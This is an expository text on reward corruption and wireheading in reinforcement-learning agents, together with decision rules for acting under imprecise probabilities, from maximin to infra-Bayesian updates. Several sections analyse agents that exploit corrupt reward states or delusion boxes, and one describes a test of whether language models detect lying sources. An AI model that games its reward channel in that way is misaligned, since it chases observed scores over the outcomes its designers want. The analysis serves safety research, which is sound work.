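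Before the agent has a model, its designers must also describe what they care about. A utility function might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent must then find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A bad match would be worse, since the agent would pursue the wrong thing with full confidence. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard grants that the approach needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

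Both ways of specifying goals are still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts agents that maximise a utility function over trajectories with agents whose goals are probability distributions g over observations. Summing log g over the observations received converts the second kind of goal into a utility. That utility depends only on observations, so an agent pursuing only this utility could satisfy it with a delusion box.

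Hibbard's reply works because the agent operates the box itself and learns from experience what the box does. If somebody else had set the box before the agent's first observation, the agent would build its model from false data and could not tell that the data was false. Caring about the actual state gives an agent a reason to look for errors in the channel, but doesn't give it a way to find them. For example, a robot whose goal is to keep the valve safe may still have to learn about the valve from a gauge it did not install.

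### The corrupt reward process

Everitt and colleagues study what such an agent can learn. Their model, which also covers the robot in the shower, is the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. If R(s) is the true reward of state s, between 0 and 1, and C_s is the corruption function in that state, then

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

The agent sees which state it is in and can learn how its actions change that state, so only the rewards are in doubt. It knows a set of worlds it might be in, but not which one it is in.

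The measure of success is regret, counted in true reward. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions from the history. Its regret in a given world over t steps is

regret = most true reward any policy could get there − true reward this policy gets

An agent's worst-case regret is its largest regret across the worlds in the set. An agent that stands in the shower forever can have the maximum regret even with a perfect observed score.

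### Why no policy works against every corruption

If the set of worlds allows every true reward function and every corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image.

1. Take any world. Its mirror world has the same states and movements, but a state with true reward R(s) now has true reward 1 − R(s).
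2. Let the mirror world's corruption function turn its input x into 1 − x before applying the original corruption. In each state it receives 1 − R(s), turns this back into R(s), and outputs the original observed reward.
3. The agent therefore sees the same thing in both worlds and acts the same way in both. If it collects a true reward of G in the original over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
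4. Let M be the most true reward that any policy could collect in the original and m the least. The policy that does worst in the original does best in the mirror world, where it collects t − m.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
6. M − m is the largest regret possible in the original world. Choosing the original so that M − m is as large as it can be gives the result.

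For example, suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower, and observes a reward of 1 per hour for both. In one world, the true reward is 1 per hour for baking and 0 for the shower. In a second world, these values are reversed. If the robot bakes for seven hours and showers for three, its regret is 3 in the first world and 7 in the second. If it bakes for all ten hours, its regret is 0 in the first and 10 in the second. If it tosses a coin at the start to choose one activity for all ten hours, its expected regret is 5 in both worlds, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret. Everitt and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

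The two mirror worlds make the agent's observations equally likely, so its odds between them stay at their prior value. A Bayesian agent that thinks an inverted world very unlikely can ignore it and do well on average if that opinion is right. The theorem is about what performance can be guaranteed, not average performance. Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. The theorem is useful because designers must then state which connection they are relying on.

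### How two corrupt states can mislead a Bayesian

An agent can perform badly even when most of its rewards are accurate. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt and then make the environment as easy as they can. The agent can reach every state and stay wherever it likes, and high rewards are plentiful. At least half the risky states have a true reward of at least one half, and so on for every other fraction. They consider one agent that maximises observed reward and another, a Bayesian agent, that seeks true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence, much as Hibbard would want. With n risky states, only two of them corrupt, both agents can have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is close to the maximum of 1 when n is large.

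For example, suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The Bayesian agent visits them all, works out which one probably has the highest true reward, and stays there. Suppose it chooses the state with an observed reward of 1.0. Its observations are consistent with a world in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the true reward of the state observed as 0.1 is 1.0. In that world, the agent collects 0.1 per step forever when it could have collected 1.0, an average regret of 0.9. With 100 states and rewards from 0.01 to 1.0, the average regret would be 0.99.

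Suspicion of high readings doesn't help. If the prior makes the agent prefer the state that reads 0.9, there is a world in which that state is truly worth 0.1 and the one that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1. If it prefers the lowest reading, the damaging world is the one with no corruption at all. Every additional observation repeats what the agent has already seen, because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. (The proof requires a prior that leaves the agent with one clear favourite in at least one world. Nearly all priors do, although some very uniform ones don't.)

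A defender of the Bayesian agent could object that this is bad luck. If the two corrupt states had been picked at random from the ten, the agent's favourite would be honest with probability 0.8. Everitt and colleagues answer that corruption is rarely random with respect to the agent's preferences, since in the shower and the boat race the agent prefers exactly the corrupt states. The agent's search causes this. If only two of 100 states have faulty sensors, but those sensors read 1.0 while the honest ones read at most 0.99, an agent that goes to the highest reading will certainly end up in a corrupt state. A *quantiliser*, which picks at random among high-scoring states, is less exposed because it does not always go to the same state.

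Everitt and colleagues ran a simple version on a grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and one to four good tiles with a reward of 0.9 each. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action from observed rewards. After a million steps, it averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward of about 0.01. It did no better with four good tiles than with one. Q-learning does not model reward corruption, so the result confirms the theorem for the agent that maximises observed reward but does not test the Bayesian agent.

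Learning is much easier when corruption occurs at random times instead of always in the same places. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that each reward reading is, at random, either a true sample or an arbitrary number. Every state then yields true samples as well as false ones, and a method that resists outliers can recover the average. Other researchers let an adversary choose where the corruption occurs but limit its total amount. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reviews this work and cites a result that limits regret to about √K + C over K episodes, where C is the total amount by which the adversary can change the transition probabilities. This bound is useful when C is small, but a fault that recurs on every visit, as the shower's does, makes C grow with the number of visits, and the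 bound grows with it.

### Observing a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other report to check a corrupt state's reward against. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about states other than the one it is in, which they call *decoupled* feedback. From state s, the agent receives a report on the reward of some other state s′, and the report may be blank. A corrupt state may give false reports about any state, while a non-corrupt state gives only true reports or blanks. At most q states are corrupt, and the designers may know that certain states are safe.

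An agent can then learn the true reward of s′ if either of two conditions holds:

- it can observe s′ from at least one state known to be safe, or
- it can observe s′ from more than 2q states.

A report from a known-safe state is enough to establish a state's true reward. Otherwise, the agent can take a majority vote of at least 2q + 1 reports. At most q of them are false, so at least q + 1 are true. The true reports all give the same value, so they win the vote even if the false ones also agree. If every state meets one of these two conditions, and the agent can get from any state to any other, it learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and its average regret then falls to zero.

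Everitt and colleagues illustrate the gain with two states, where each reward is 0 or 1 and at most one state is corrupt. The pairs below list the rewards of state 1 and state 2, in that order.

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

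Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt, or (0, 1) if neither is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, each state provides feedback on both states' rewards, and the agent sees (0, 1) from each. These must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

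The example has only two observers for each state, but guaranteeing an answer in advance takes more than 2q = 2. It works because the reports happen to agree, and q + 1 matching reports are always enough. If state 1 had reported (0, 1) and state 2 had reported (1, 0), the agent would know that one of them was corrupt but would need a third observer to tell which.

The theorem proves that learning is possible but not that it is efficient. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has seen every state from everywhere it can. On an open five-by-five grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, the proof's upper bound on the expected time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, though a sensible agent would need far fewer.

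Choosing q also requires an assumption about causes, because a single fault can corrupt many observers. If faulty wiring serves a hundred gauges, each gauge counts as a corrupt observer, so q has to be at least 100 and the agent needs more than 200 reports. When someone stages every observation, all the observers are corrupt, and no number of them is enough. Everitt and colleagues note that the impossibility result still holds in the decoupled setting if nothing limits the corruption, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

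### Which sources of feedback qualify

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues think two alternatives meet them under fairly realistic assumptions. In one, a supervisor evaluates situations while the agent is back in its secured laboratory, which satisfies the first condition. In the other, the agent learns values from stories, and because it can hear a story about showers in almost any room, the number of observers may well exceed 2q.

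Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case, because the supervisor's actions are mainly informative about states close to the current one. Everitt and colleagues construct an example with two states, pictured here as rooms. When the robot waits in room 2, it always sees the supervisor choose room 2, but half the time they end up in room 1. One possible explanation is that the supervisor wants room 2 and the choice fails half the time. Another is that the supervisor wants room 1 and chooses it, the choice succeeds half the time, and something in room 2 makes the robot misread the action. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the robot considers misreading less likely, it will settle in room 2, and if it is wrong, it will have the maximum regret. This can happen even though the robot treats what it sees only as evidence about what the supervisor wants.

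These conclusions hold for corruption that depends on where the agent is, such as a short circuit in the bathroom that garbles reports there. But a supervisor who is mistaken about showers gives the same wrong report in every room, so a majority vote over rooms would confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors of judgement need different assumptions. They suggest combining several kinds of feedback, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

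They also make two assumptions that matter for an agent in doubt about its senses. The first is that the agent always knows which state it is in. An agent whose location signal could be false might believe it was in the secured laboratory when it was not, and would then trust reports it should doubt. The second is that the corruption function is fixed, whereas an agent with a delusion box can change it. The recovery result therefore applies to an agent that seeks the truth and does not tamper with its own channel.

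### Whether language models use a cross-check

The theorem assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from the extra reports. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested that assumption on language models. The model reads the log of a game with two buttons, only one of which gives a point. A source reports the result of each press and is accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the buttons may have swapped roles, the source may have started reporting the opposite of every result, both may have happened, or neither. The log is the same if the buttons swapped and the source is honest as it is if they didn't swap and the source is lying, as in Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds.

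Nik Khah then adds one verified record, which shows a later round's actual result next to what the source reported. This record serves as an observation from a known-safe state. Since a source that starts lying never stops, the record proves the source honest if the two results match and lying if they don't. The model has to answer "honest" or "lying" with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often it was right over 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings.

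| Model | Lying source | Honest source, no swap | Honest source, buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.996 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The two larger models almost never missed a liar but often judged an honest source to be lying. The clearest evidence is that the 72B model was wrong 38% of the time when nothing had changed, although it was always right about the same logs when the prompt included the answer, so it could read them. The results for swapped buttons are weaker evidence, because the 72B model and Llama sometimes gave the wrong answer even when the prompt included the right one. Llama's result without a swap is also doubtful, because a record that agreed with the source made Llama less accurate even when it had already been told in the prompt that the source was honest.

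Irrelevant details affected the verdict on honest sources. With no swap, the 72B model's accuracy was 0.35 lower when the record was about the sixth round instead of the fifth. Llama's was 0.22 lower when the answer letter for "honest" came after the other answer letter in the alphabetical pool. Neither detail made much difference to the verdict on liars.

This false alarm rate would make the check nearly useless where lying is rare. If 5% of sources lie, and a model flags all of them along with 38% of the honest ones, only about 12% of the flagged sources are liars. An agent that reversed every report from flagged sources would mostly turn true reports into false ones.

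The models are from 2024 and well behind those of 2026, and Nik Khah leaves open whether a model that could reason before answering would clear more of the honest sources. It probably would, since the logic requires only one comparison. The experiment does show that supplying the right evidence and getting an agent to use it are separate problems.

After identifying a false source, a model still has to act on that evidence. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new buttons wins, when the only information about them came from the same source. If the source always reports the opposite of the truth, the correct choice is the button it reports as losing. On logs where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they followed its report about the new buttons more than 80% of the time. Llama did better but still acted on its own verdict in fewer than half the cases. Because the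 prompts were separate, no model could see its earlier verdict when it chose.

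## Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

A designer who knows only that at most q states are corrupt has no probability for any particular pattern of corruption. The operator of an unfamiliar gauge may be in a similar position. Suppose the engineers can justify only that s, the probability of a stuck gauge, lies between 0.01 and 0.8. That range includes the valve robot's threshold of about 0.66, so expected utility doesn't determine whether the robot should open the valve or call a person.

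The robot can keep the whole range of values for s. Its belief is then a *set of probabilities*, or credal set, containing every distribution it regards as admissible, one for each value of s. When a reading arrives, the robot applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Each action then has a range of expected utilities, so the robot needs a rule for choosing between ranges.

### Maximin expected utility

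The best-known rule is *maximin expected utility*, which picks the action with the best worst case over the set C:

value(action) = min over p in C of Σ p(state) × U(action, state)

After a "safe" reading, the valve robot's figures are as follows.

| Value of s | Probability of danger | Value of opening | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 8.6 | 2 |
| 0.405 (the midpoint) | 0.051 | 4.4 | 2 |
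| 0.8 | 0.084 | 0.7 | 2 |

The worst case for opening is about 0.7 and the worst case for calling is 2, so the robot calls. A robot that maximised expected utility at the midpoint would open.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule an axiomatic foundation, as Savage had done for expected utility. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if by maximin, with some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) Several of the axioms are familiar, such as the requirement that an act at least as good in every state be at least as good overall, but two set the theory apart.

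Suppose one of two pipes is leaking and the robot has no idea which. Sealing the leaking pipe is worth 10 and sealing the sound one is worth 0. Each option has a worst case of 0, so the robot is indifferent between them. If it tosses a fair coin to decide, its expected utility is 5 whichever pipe is leaking, so it prefers the coin toss to either option. The axiom of *uncertainty aversion* allows this preference. It says that an agent who is indifferent between two acts must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

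The other axiom, *certainty-independence*, weakens the ordinary independence axiom, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never changes which is better. Worst-case choice between the pipes violates ordinary independence. Mixing "seal the left pipe" half and half with itself leaves a worst case of 0, while mixing "seal the right pipe" half and half with "seal the left pipe" raises the worst case to 5. Gilboa and Schmeidler require only that mixing with a sure payoff, which can't hedge anything, leaves preferences unchanged. This lets their theory accommodate Ellsberg's urn.

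The theorem recovers the set from an agent's preferences but doesn't help a designer decide what the set should be, and the agent's choice can depend heavily on the set. If the engineers lower the top of the range from 0.8 to 0.65, the worst case for opening rises above 2 and the robot opens. Choosing an endpoint is difficult in the same way as choosing a single probability, although an endpoint may be easier to defend.

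Maximin can also give up a large gain to avoid a smaller loss. The robot gives up 6.6 by calling if s is really 0.01, whereas opening would fall short of calling by at most 1.3. Under a rule that minimised the largest possible regret, the robot would therefore open, even with the same set of probabilities.

### Weighted and permissive rules

A rule that goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives some weight to the best case. If α is the weight on the worst case, the value of opening is

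0.7α + 8.6(1 − α)

The robot opens as long as α is below about 0.84. Setting α to 1 gives maximin, and setting it to 0 gives pure optimism. Badings and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning agents are often optimistic while exploring, assuming the best admissible model so that they try actions they know little about. But the evidence about the gauge doesn't determine α, so somebody has to choose it.

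The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule. An action is admissible only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member of the set. Levi added further conditions that depend on the agent's values, but more than one action may satisfy them all. For the valve, opening is best when s is 0.05 and calling is best when s is 0.8, so both meet the first condition.

Levi's rule can also forbid what maximin recommends. In the leaking pipes example, suppose the robot can't toss a coin but can call a person, for a guaranteed utility of 4. Maximin picks the call, since each seal has a worst case of 0. But whatever probability the robot gives to a leak on the left, at least one of the seals has an expected utility of 5 or more. Calling is therefore not the best option under any probability in the set, so Levi's rule excludes it. This reasoning will matter to someone who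 thinks one of those probabilities is correct, though unknown, but not to someone who wants a guaranteed minimum.

### Planning with an unknown observation channel

The valve problem takes one step. For longer problems, researchers replace the exact probabilities in a partially observable Markov decision process with sets. Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, give imperfect knowledge of a sensor's accuracy as one reason for doing so. The usual aim is the policy whose expected return is highest in its worst admissible model:

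best policy = argmax over policies of (min over models M of expected return in M)

The set often consists of intervals, one for each probability. Their endpoints can't all be reached at once, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In an example from Badings and colleagues, one outcome has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and the only alternative has one between 0.2 and 0.4. The first outcome's probability must therefore be at least 0.6.

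In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent, "nature", that picks probabilities from the set to minimise the agent's reward. They show that models with uncertain observations can be rewritten as models in which only the movement between states is uncertain, so their results also apply to uncertain sensors. The main question is whether nature picks once or can pick again at every step. In their example, a dented blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, whereas wind changes the probability from one moment to the next.

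The two assumptions give the same value when the agent can see the state and nature's options in one state don't constrain its options in another. Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can differ when the state is hidden. To see why, suppose a robot has a gauge that is always right unless its wires are crossed, in which case it always reads the opposite of the truth. The robot has no idea how likely crossed wires are, but it has a test valve that it knows is safe.

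- If the wiring is fixed, the robot tries the gauge on the test valve, learns whether the wires are crossed and then reads its own valve correctly. It opens if the valve is safe and calls if not. With the original payoffs this is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, however likely crossed wires were.
- If something can swap the wires between readings, the test reveals nothing about the next reading. The best guarantee is then to call whatever the gauge reads, which is worth 2.

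The order of moves also matters. The coin toss between the two pipes guarantees 5 only if the leak can't depend on how the coin lands. If an opponent sees which pipe the robot is about to seal and makes the other one leak, the toss is worth nothing. An operator who gives only a range for a sensor's accuracy therefore leaves open whether the probability can depend on the robot's choice. A worn part suggests a fixed probability, while an intruder who watches the robot suggests the least favourable case, in which the opponent acts after seeing that choice.

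Sometimes the doubt is about which of a few models is right, for instance because experts disagree. Bovy, Suilen and Probine (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, look for one policy whose worst result across a finite list of models is as good as possible, where the models may differ in their observations, movements and rewards. They show that this is a special case of an ordinary partially observable problem with a set of starting beliefs, and compute policies for extended versions of standard test problems. The valve robot's problem has this form, with "working" and "stuck" as the two models and the range for s as the set of starting beliefs about which one holds.

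All these methods need the set in advance. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead starts with a policy and a minimum acceptable value, and calculates how far the observation probabilities can depart from the assumed ones before the policy's value falls below that minimum. For the policy "open after a 'safe' reading" and a minimum value of 2, s may be as high as 0.66. An engineer may find it easier to judge whether a gauge is at least that good than to specify an interval.

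### When evidence widens the set

Evidence often narrows a set of probabilities, but it can also widen it. If the valve robot's gauge reads "dangerous", it isn't stuck, and every member of the set gives the same probability of danger, 0.67. If the gauge reads "safe", the probabilities of danger, which were all exactly 0.1 before the reading, range from 0.013 to 0.084.

The gauge with doubtful wiring is a more extreme case. Let c be the probability that the wires are crossed. After a "safe" reading,

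P(danger) = 0.1c / [0.1c + 0.9(1 − c)]

After a "safe" reading, the valve is certainly safe if c is 0 and certainly dangerous if c is 1. Since c can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the reading widens the probability of danger from exactly 0.1 to the whole range from 0 to 1. A "dangerous" reading has the same effect, with the two extremes reversed. This is an example of *dilation*, in which an agent's set of probabilities for some claim gets wider whatever the agent observes.

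The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses an example by the philosopher Roger White. He takes a claim you know nothing about and its negation, and writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and then tosses it. Before you look, your probability for heads is 1/2. Once you see which sentence landed face up, it spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1. White finds this absurd. You knew before looking that either sentence would have this effect, so it is hard to explain why your probability didn't already cover that range.

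Defenders of sets reply by pointing to the individual members. The encyclopedia describes the set as a committee whose members each hold exact probabilities. A member who is confident of the claim should take its appearance as evidence for heads, and one who doubts it should take it as evidence for tails. Each has learned correctly, and they disagree afterwards because they disagreed beforehand about how to read the evidence. The committee's state after seeing the claim also differs from its state after seeing the negation, even though the range for heads is the same in both cases. This seems a good answer to the charge that the set is badly formed, but it leaves open what an agent should do with the set.

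Dilation can make a maximin agent act against its own plan. If opening a dangerous valve loses 20 instead of 100, opening without looking at the doubtful gauge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The best plan is to open the valve regardless of the reading, which is worth 7 for every value of c. But once the robot has looked, its set includes a probability of 1 that the valve is dangerous. The worst case for opening is now −20, so the robot calls and gets 2.

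If the robot can foresee this, it will accept a loss of up to 5 to avoid looking at the gauge. This is an awkward result for a theory of how to treat doubtful senses. An expected-utility maximiser never accepts a loss to avoid free evidence, because it can always act as it would have acted without it. The maximin robot could do the same, but once it has seen the reading, its rule gives it no reason to.

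A narrower set produces less dilation. If c lies between 0.4 and 0.6, either reading widens the probability of danger from 0.1 to a range of only 0.07 to 0.14, and the robot still opens. Dilation therefore gives a designer a practical reason to exclude extreme values of c wherever the evidence allows.

### Sets too wide to learn from

Very wide sets have the opposite fault, because evidence does not change them at all. Bayes' rule multiplies each member's odds by the same factor. If a set contains every probability from 0 to 1, its odds range from zero to infinity, and multiplying that range by 2 or by a million leaves it unchanged. However many readings the agent takes, it ends with the set it started with. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

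Unlike the full range from 0 to 1, a slightly narrower set of probabilities can shift substantially with evidence. If the probabilities run from 0.01 to 0.99 and ten independent readings each favour a hypothesis by a factor of 2, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024 and the lowest probability rises from 0.01 to 0.91.

The statistician Peter Walley, a founder of the modern theory, did not see this as a problem, because he thought total ignorance was a trivial state and didn't expect a model of it to be useful. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that the set from 0 to 1 never legitimately describes anyone's belief. Others would change the update rule so that the agent discards members of the set under which the evidence was extremely improbable, though according to the encyclopedia the details still need work. All three responses give up the idea that an agent can model a sensor it knows nothing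 about by admitting every probability. The agent has to exclude some probabilities before its evidence can exclude more. Even a narrow set stays exactly as wide as it was if two hypotheses predict every observation equally well, as with a perfect simulation.

### Elga's two bets

An agent with separate buying and selling prices can escape the sure losses in the betting arguments for exact probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, attacks the same agent for refusing a sure gain. Let H be any claim, such as "the gauge is stuck". Someone offers two bets, one straight after the other:

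- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. The agent knows in advance that both will be offered, cares only about money and learns nothing about H between the two offers. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one bet, because rejecting both is worse than accepting both whether or not H is true.

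An agent with an exact probability p for H always satisfies the premise. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

If the probability of H can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A's expected value runs from −5 to 12.5 and Bet B's from −7.5 to 10. A rule that treats each bet as optional, such as Levi's without its extra conditions, permits the agent to reject both. Elga thinks rejecting both is irrational, but admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

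A stricter rule could avoid the problem by telling the agent to bet as if its probability were the midpoint, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga argues that if it is unreasonable to demand an exact probability on vague evidence, it is just as unreasonable to demand an exact price.

That leaves rules that link the two decisions, of which he considers three:

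1. Rejecting Bet A might narrow the agent's probabilities to the range that justified the rejection, 0.6 to 0.8, so that it then accepts Bet B. But choosing to wear a rain poncho shouldn't make anyone more confident of rain. The agent would be changing its mind without new evidence.
2. The agent might form a plan, on rejecting Bet A, to accept Bet B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. If she faces Bet B after rejecting Bet A, her options have exactly the same consequences as they would if nobody had ever offered her Bet A. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept in one case and not in the other.
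3. One might call the pair of rejections irrational although each rejection is fine on its own. Elga makes the same reply, because Sally's past would again change what rationality requires of her.

The original version of the paper counted maximin among the rules that permit rejecting both bets, a mistake that Elga (2012) corrects in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Suppose the agent expects to follow maximin at the second step as well. If it accepts Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, since that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If it rejects Bet A, it will also reject Bet B, whose worst case is a loss, and end with nothing. Looking ahead, it therefore accepts both bets. Elga concedes that maximin escapes his argument, but adds that the rule sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information, as it did with the doubtful gauge.

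Philosophers including Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, pointed out that some rules for sets do forbid rejecting both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and that a rule may reasonably permit an agent to reject both bets as long as it doesn't require this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that even if no good decision rule existed, this would not show that sets are a bad model of belief, since any agent that can't rank some of its options will have trouble with sequences of choices.

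A maximin agent will reject Bet A and then Bet B unless it knows in advance that Bet B is coming. It's less clear that an agent without this knowledge has done anything wrong, because it never had the chance to choose both bets together. But robots often make long series of decisions without knowing what choices will come next, so a maximin robot could forgo many sure gains without breaking any rule that Elga's argument supports.

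### Whether Knightian uncertainty needs its own rule

Some Bayesians think this whole approach is mistaken, because "Knightian uncertainty" is a label for several ordinary limitations of a reasoner with finite time and memory. The reasoner may not have thought of the true hypothesis, or it may be unable to extract an exact number from its own judgement, much as a person can estimate the age of a fossil to the nearest million years but not to the nearest minute. They argue that neither limitation calls for a new kind of probability. The reasoner can expect surprises, put a high value on finding new hypotheses, delay its decision, and allow for large changes in its current estimate. When it has to act, it should use the average of the probabilities that seem reasonable, since it can't avoid making a choice.

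For the valve, that means giving the unknown s a distribution. If every value from 0.01 to 0.8 seems equally plausible, the average is 0.405 and the robot opens the valve. It can reach this answer without believing that 0.405 is well founded.

Defenders of sets argue that some evidence is too unspecific to justify an exact probability, however much memory or computing power the reasoner has. Elga, who states their case before attacking it, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. On the defenders' view, this evidence doesn't justify an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. An operator facing a possible saboteur could make the same objection to an exact value for s.

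A bounded Bayesian and a maximin agent may both hold vague beliefs, search for new hypotheses and postpone decisions. They disagree when the robot must open or call, since averaging leads to one action and guarding against the worst case leads to the other. The Bayesian argument that an agent must turn uncertainty into a number in order to act assumes that the agent aims to maximise expected utility. A maximin agent can act without that number. Whether an agent *should* do so depends on its aims and the guarantees it needs, and redescribing the uncertainty doesn't settle this.

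### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020. It keeps the worst-case rule but changes how the agent learns, to stop new evidence from overturning a good plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version that a computer can run.

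Each member of the agent's set is now a pair. One part is a probability distribution μ over histories, scaled by a number λ. The other part is an offset b, which is a fixed amount of value. If f gives the return from each complete history, the member's valuation is

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

The agent scores a policy by the lowest of these valuations and picks the policy with the highest score. Before any evidence, λ is 1 and b is 0, so the rule is ordinary maximin.

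When an observation rules out part of the tree of possible histories, an ordinary update deletes that part and rescales the rest. The infra-Bayesian update also removes it from μ, but adds the value the agent would have obtained there to b:

new b = old b + λ × (expected return from the branches now ruled out)

The agent then rescales all the members together, which doesn't change how they rank its options.

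The doubtful gauge example shows the difference. Suppose opening a dangerous valve means a loss of 20, and the robot, having planned to open the valve whatever the gauge reads, now sees "safe". The table shows how much each branch contributes to the value the robot expected at the start. Only the two extreme cases matter, because every value in between is an average of them.

| | Wires correct | Wires crossed | Worst case |
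|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over from the "dangerous" branch | −2 | 9 | |
| Opening now | 9 | −2 | |
| Calling now | 1.8 | 0.2 | |
| Total if the robot opens | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total if the robot calls | −0.2 | 9.2 | −0.2 |

An ordinary maximin robot would call at this point. The infra-Bayesian robot opens, as it planned, so it has no reason to give anything up to avoid reading the gauge. If the wires are crossed, opening now is a mistake, but the plan would have done well after a "dangerous" reading, and the offset includes that in the calculation.

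Elga's objection to plans also applies to this method. The "dangerous" reading didn't happen, so why should the robot care what it would have earned if it had? Two robots with the same beliefs and options could choose differently because they had different plans for a situation that neither is in. A supporter can answer that a robot that keeps to its plan is guaranteed 7 at the start, while one that reconsiders is guaranteed only 2 if it looks. This reply is strong for a designer, who chooses the rule before any readings arrive, but weaker for a robot already standing at the valve.

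### Tests on bandits

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on *bandits*, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between levers, or "arms", with unknown payoffs. They first gave it a set with one member, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's, as the theory predicts.

The main test of Knightian uncertainty has two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism resets each arm's probability of giving 1 at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. Its worst possible regret is 0.3 per step, when the probability is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always pulls arm 1 could have a regret of 0.5 per step.

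Aryal and colleagues report that the infra-Bayesian agent had the lower worst-case regret, but the comparison is weak. Each of their Bayesian agents was certain of one corner of the permitted range, and arm 1 is the better choice at only one of the four corners (0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2). They state that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have pulled arm 2. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian agent can do badly with an arbitrary and overconfident prior, but not that worst-case choice does better than a sensible prior.

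The agent also learns nothing in this test. It would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 had given a reward more often for a thousand steps, because a hostile mechanism could be luring it. This caution is reasonable if such a mechanism is a serious possibility, but otherwise it wastes reward.

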